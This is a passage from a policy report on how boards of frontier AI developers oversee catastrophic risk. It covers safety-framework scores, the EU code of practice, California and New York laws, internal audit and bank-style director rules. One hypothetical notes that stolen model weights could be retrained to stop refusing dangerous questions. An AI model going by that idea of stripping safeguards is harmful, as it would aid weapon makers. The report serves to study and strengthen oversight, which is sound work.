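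An independent director still needs to be able to follow the test results. A developer could get both independence and expertise by appointing, say, an epidemiologist who has spent years assessing biological threats and has never worked for an AI company. Most of the counts of AI expertise on boards would not include that person.

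## What do rules and safety frameworks for frontier developers ask of their boards?

The laws and codes for frontier developers cover the catastrophic risks that the general guides for directors leave out, but they require very little of directors. The European Union's code of practice calls for a board committee or a similar body to oversee these risks, and under a California law, directors receive some of their employees' warnings. Neither sets a minimum for what directors must know about AI. New York's law doesn't mention directors in its main requirements.

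Developers also publish their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they test their models for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. These frameworks say more about boards than the American laws do, though most say very little.

### How 12 developers' frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and smaller developers such as Cohere.

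The researchers, from the safety organisation SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying, analysing, reducing and governing risks. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Saying that the company "will" do something scored higher than saying it "may". Overall, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

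One of the governance criteria asks whether a board committee oversees decisions involving risk:

- OpenAI scored 90%. Its board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse what management decides.
- Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90%, because its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions.
- Anthropic scored 25%. Its board approves the framework and receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but the framework names no risk committee.
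- The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

A board with a low score may still pay attention to AI risk, because the researchers read only the frameworks. Meta is among the nine, although it tells shareholders in its filings which board committee oversees AI. Anthropic's 25% also seems harsh for a board that approves the policy and sees the test reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, receives the same reports and must be consulted on changes to the policy, but the researchers scored that under a different criterion (75%).

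None of the 65 criteria covers what directors know, though several cover other people's expertise. To score well, a framework should describe the expertise of the people who search for unknown risks, the outsiders who check the company's tests, and the committee that advises management. A company could still score 90% with a board committee whose members had no background in AI and had never read a model's test results.

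Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether commitments exist, not whether they work well. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. That warrants some caution about G42's score but has little effect on the findings about boards, since G42 was one of the nine.

The scores are already somewhat out of date. In February 2026, after the researchers had finished scoring, Anthropic released a new version of its framework that removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, along with a long explanation of the change. Directors can check a firm promise to pause by asking whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the company has stopped. Without one, management has to weigh the danger against what competitors are doing, and directors need to understand more to judge how well it has done that.

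xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both lost points for replacing firm commitments with optional ones. xAI, for example, dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Other frameworks have probably changed since, because California now requires large developers to review theirs at least once a year.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that these companies can sign to show they comply. They can also comply in other ways.

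The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, goes into more detail about boards than either of the American laws. Signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The code describes an arrangement that it presumes to be good enough, with four jobs:

1. A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees how the company manages systemic risk. An independent council or similar body can do this instead.
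2. The executives who run research and products manage the risks that their work creates.
3. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. This person must not also run research or products.
4. Somebody such as the head of internal audit tells the board, or the independent body, whether the whole system is adequate.

This would change how some developers work. If the head of research also signs off the safety tests, for example, one of those jobs would have to go to someone else. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) warned that the code's compliance and audit structures might conflict with companies' existing arrangements. That is a real drawback, but the change is largely meant to separate the people who build a model from the people who check it.

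The code comes closest to addressing directors' knowledge in a measure on resources, under which people responsible for systemic risk must get appropriate staff, money and computing power, and "access to information and knowledge". This includes members of a board committee that oversees systemic risk, who could use the measure to ask for briefings or an independent adviser. But the measure only requires that knowledge be available to them. A director who never asked for a briefing would not obviously breach the code, which has no test of whether committee members can understand a report.

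Because the code lets companies use an independent body, a company could also comply while its directors stayed fairly uninvolved. The directors would still have to oversee the resources for managing systemic risk, but a separate council could handle the rest of the oversight.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025*, applies most of its rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights, and risks from models used only inside the company. The ninth subject is "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out the rest. The law does not require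 those practices to involve the board.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions do mention directors. A large developer must give employees who work on the most serious safety risks a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. It must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director of wrongdoing, that director doesn't get to see it.

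If an engineer on the biosecurity team reports that managers cut tests short to meet a release date, the law requires the company to tell the directors, even though the engineer's manager might prefer that the board not hear about it. This requirement partly addresses the problem Helen Toner described at OpenAI, where directors depended on management even to learn of a major launch.

The rule has gaps. The report could reach directors almost three months later, long after the model's release. The rule covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a software engineer on another team who noticed the problem might not qualify. Directors don't have to act on the report, but ignoring it would be a legal risk, because a written warning makes it easier to show the conscious neglect that a Caremark claim requires.

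New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's law, including the phrase "internal governance practices". Its requirements for frameworks and incident reports don't mention boards or directors. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement that names its main owners and three people for officials to contact, but the Act doesn't require it to name its directors.

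In both states, officials may get more regular information than the board. Large developers must send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. Neither law requires them to give directors the same summaries, though a sensible board would ask for them.

Both laws also allow fines for a large developer that breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York. This gives legal force to a developer's promises about its board. If a framework says that a board committee can demand reports and management refuses to provide one, the state's attorney general could argue that the company has broken the law. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation in California.

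The fines could also discourage developers from making such promises, because a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the board out of the framework so that there is no promise to break. But a developer that has already made a promise can't drop it without disclosing it, because both laws require it to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

The table shows what each instrument asks for:

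| Instrument | A board committee? | Information for directors? | Knowledge required of directors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria used by Stelling and colleagues | Yes, or another board-level body | Regular reports on risk | None |
| EU code of practice | Yes, or an independent body | Assurance that risk management is adequate, and access to "information and knowledge" | No minimum |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Employees' safety reports, at least quarterly | None |
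| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | None specified | None |

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Internal audit is one way to help a board know when to use its committee's powers, which even a board with a strong committee may not know. Schuett's proposal for internal audit rests on the widely used Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second is the specialists who help, monitor and challenge the first. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

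At a frontier developer, the first line might be a research team that wants to release a new model. A safety team in the second line tests the model and concludes that it is below the threshold for biological weapons. The auditor checks whether the safety team ran all its planned tests and whether the summary for the board matches the original data, but doesn't repeat the tests. The auditor then reports the findings to the board's audit committee, without needing the chief executive's permission.

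Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These studies are weak evidence that audit caused the improvements, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. They also come from industries other than AI. Financial auditors know what correct accounts look like, but nobody yet has an equally settled idea of how to test correctly for dangerous capabilities.

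The EU's code includes most of this proposal, since it assigns the fourth job to someone with an internal audit team "or equivalent". The companies' frameworks include much less of it. In the SaferAI study, seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest at 50%. The seven included OpenAI and Naver, which did best on board committees, so their frameworks give directors considerable authority but no auditors of their own.

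Outside auditors could do some of the same work. Anthropic promised in its framework to have a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers working within that limit can confirm that testers followed the procedure without noticing that the procedure was bad.

### Amodei's plan for legislation

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for a US law on frontier AI. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what the people who build AI and the societies that govern it choose to do, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training.

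None of these measures depends on directors understanding AI. They would work by producing evidence that is not fully under management's control, and by giving the government the power to act on it. This fits Amodei's warning that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). If he is right, it would be odd to rely mainly on those companies' own boards.

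The plan could still help boards a great deal if the law let evaluators inside a lab speak to the board as well as to officials. Evaluators would see far more than a director does in a quarterly meeting, so they would give directors a well-informed source outside management. If they could speak only to officials, a regulator might learn that a model was dangerous before the board did.

Amodei also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give most boards time to meet, hear from the evaluators and get a second opinion, though it is not meant for directors. At present, a model could be doing research inside the company before the board has had a chance to discuss it.

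Amodei runs Anthropic, which the law would cover, and rules that suit the company may be harder on its competitors. That is a good reason to examine the details closely, but it doesn't weaken the case for independent evidence.

### More knowledge or better evidence?

The general guides are meant to improve boards by teaching directors, while the rules for frontier developers are mostly meant to get better information to boards or to the government. An example shows how either approach can fail without the other.

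Suppose management tells a board that a new model scored well below the threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon. The testers used the version meant for customers, which refuses many dangerous questions. Someone who stole the model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing, making it much more helpful to a weapon maker than the tests suggested.

Directors who know the subject but have no independent evidence would ask which version the testers used. An honest and well-prepared executive would tell them, and the directors would find the problem. If the executive didn't know, or gave a reassuring but wrong answer, the directors would probably miss it.

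Now suppose the directors know very little but have a 60-page report from an internal auditor, which mentions on page 40 that the testers used the customer version. Unless the auditor explains why this matters, the directors will probably overlook it. The auditor might not explain it if the company's procedure allowed testers to use that version, because nobody would have broken a rule.

Directors with both the knowledge and the report would see the problem and could insist on another test.

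The case for directors knowing about AI is that the board has to decide what to look into. The audit committee approves the auditor's plan, and it won't ask the auditor to check for a problem it has never heard of. Directors also have to decide what to do when experts disagree, which is likely in a field this new. But knowledge goes out of date within a year or two, and it doesn't show directors what management has left out.

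Evidence can reveal what management has left out, and it doesn't depend on one or two unusually well-informed directors staying on the board. It also lets outsiders check whether directors acted on what they were told. It fails if management influences the people who produce it, for example by setting the auditors' pay, or if directors can't tell which findings are serious.

Legislators can require both independent evidence and knowledgeable directors, and directors need fairly little knowledge here. A director could learn in an afternoon why it matters which version of a model the testers used. If a legislator could require only one, independent evidence would be the better choice, because knowledge is no use to a board that has no evidence to apply it to, whereas a board with good evidence can hire an adviser to explain it.

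### What banks' directors have to show

Banking regulators require both knowledgeable directors and internal controls. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, every member of a bank's board must have enough knowledge, skill and experience to do the job, and the board as a whole must be able to understand the bank's activities and main risks. The European Central Bank assesses proposed directors at the euro area's largest banks and can reject them. Banks must also have internal controls and independent risk management.

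Governments don't leave the choice of a large bank's directors entirely to shareholders, because much of the cost of a failure falls on depositors, taxpayers and other banks. A disaster caused by a frontier model could do far more harm to people outside the company, so the reason for these rules applies even more strongly to frontier AI.

Copying the test would be difficult, though. Thousands of people have spent years managing credit risk, so a bank can recruit an experienced director who has never worked for it. Far fewer people have tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and many of those who have done so have worked for the developers or own shares in them. A strict requirement for experience could fill boards with the developers' former employees, who may know the right questions but be reluctant to press for answers.

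The supervisor would also need enough expertise to judge the candidates. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the EU code, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also complained that nobody at the EU's AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments. Such an office would struggle to judge whether a director understood the latest models.

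The requirement for the board as a whole would be easier to adapt than the one for each director. Rules could require a frontier developer to show that its directors can together understand its main catastrophic risks. One director might be an epidemiologist, another might have run security for a company that foreign spies often attacked, and a third might have tested AI systems at a university. A supervisor could check this by giving the whole board a real test report on an older model, with the conclusion removed, and asking whether the directors would have released the model.
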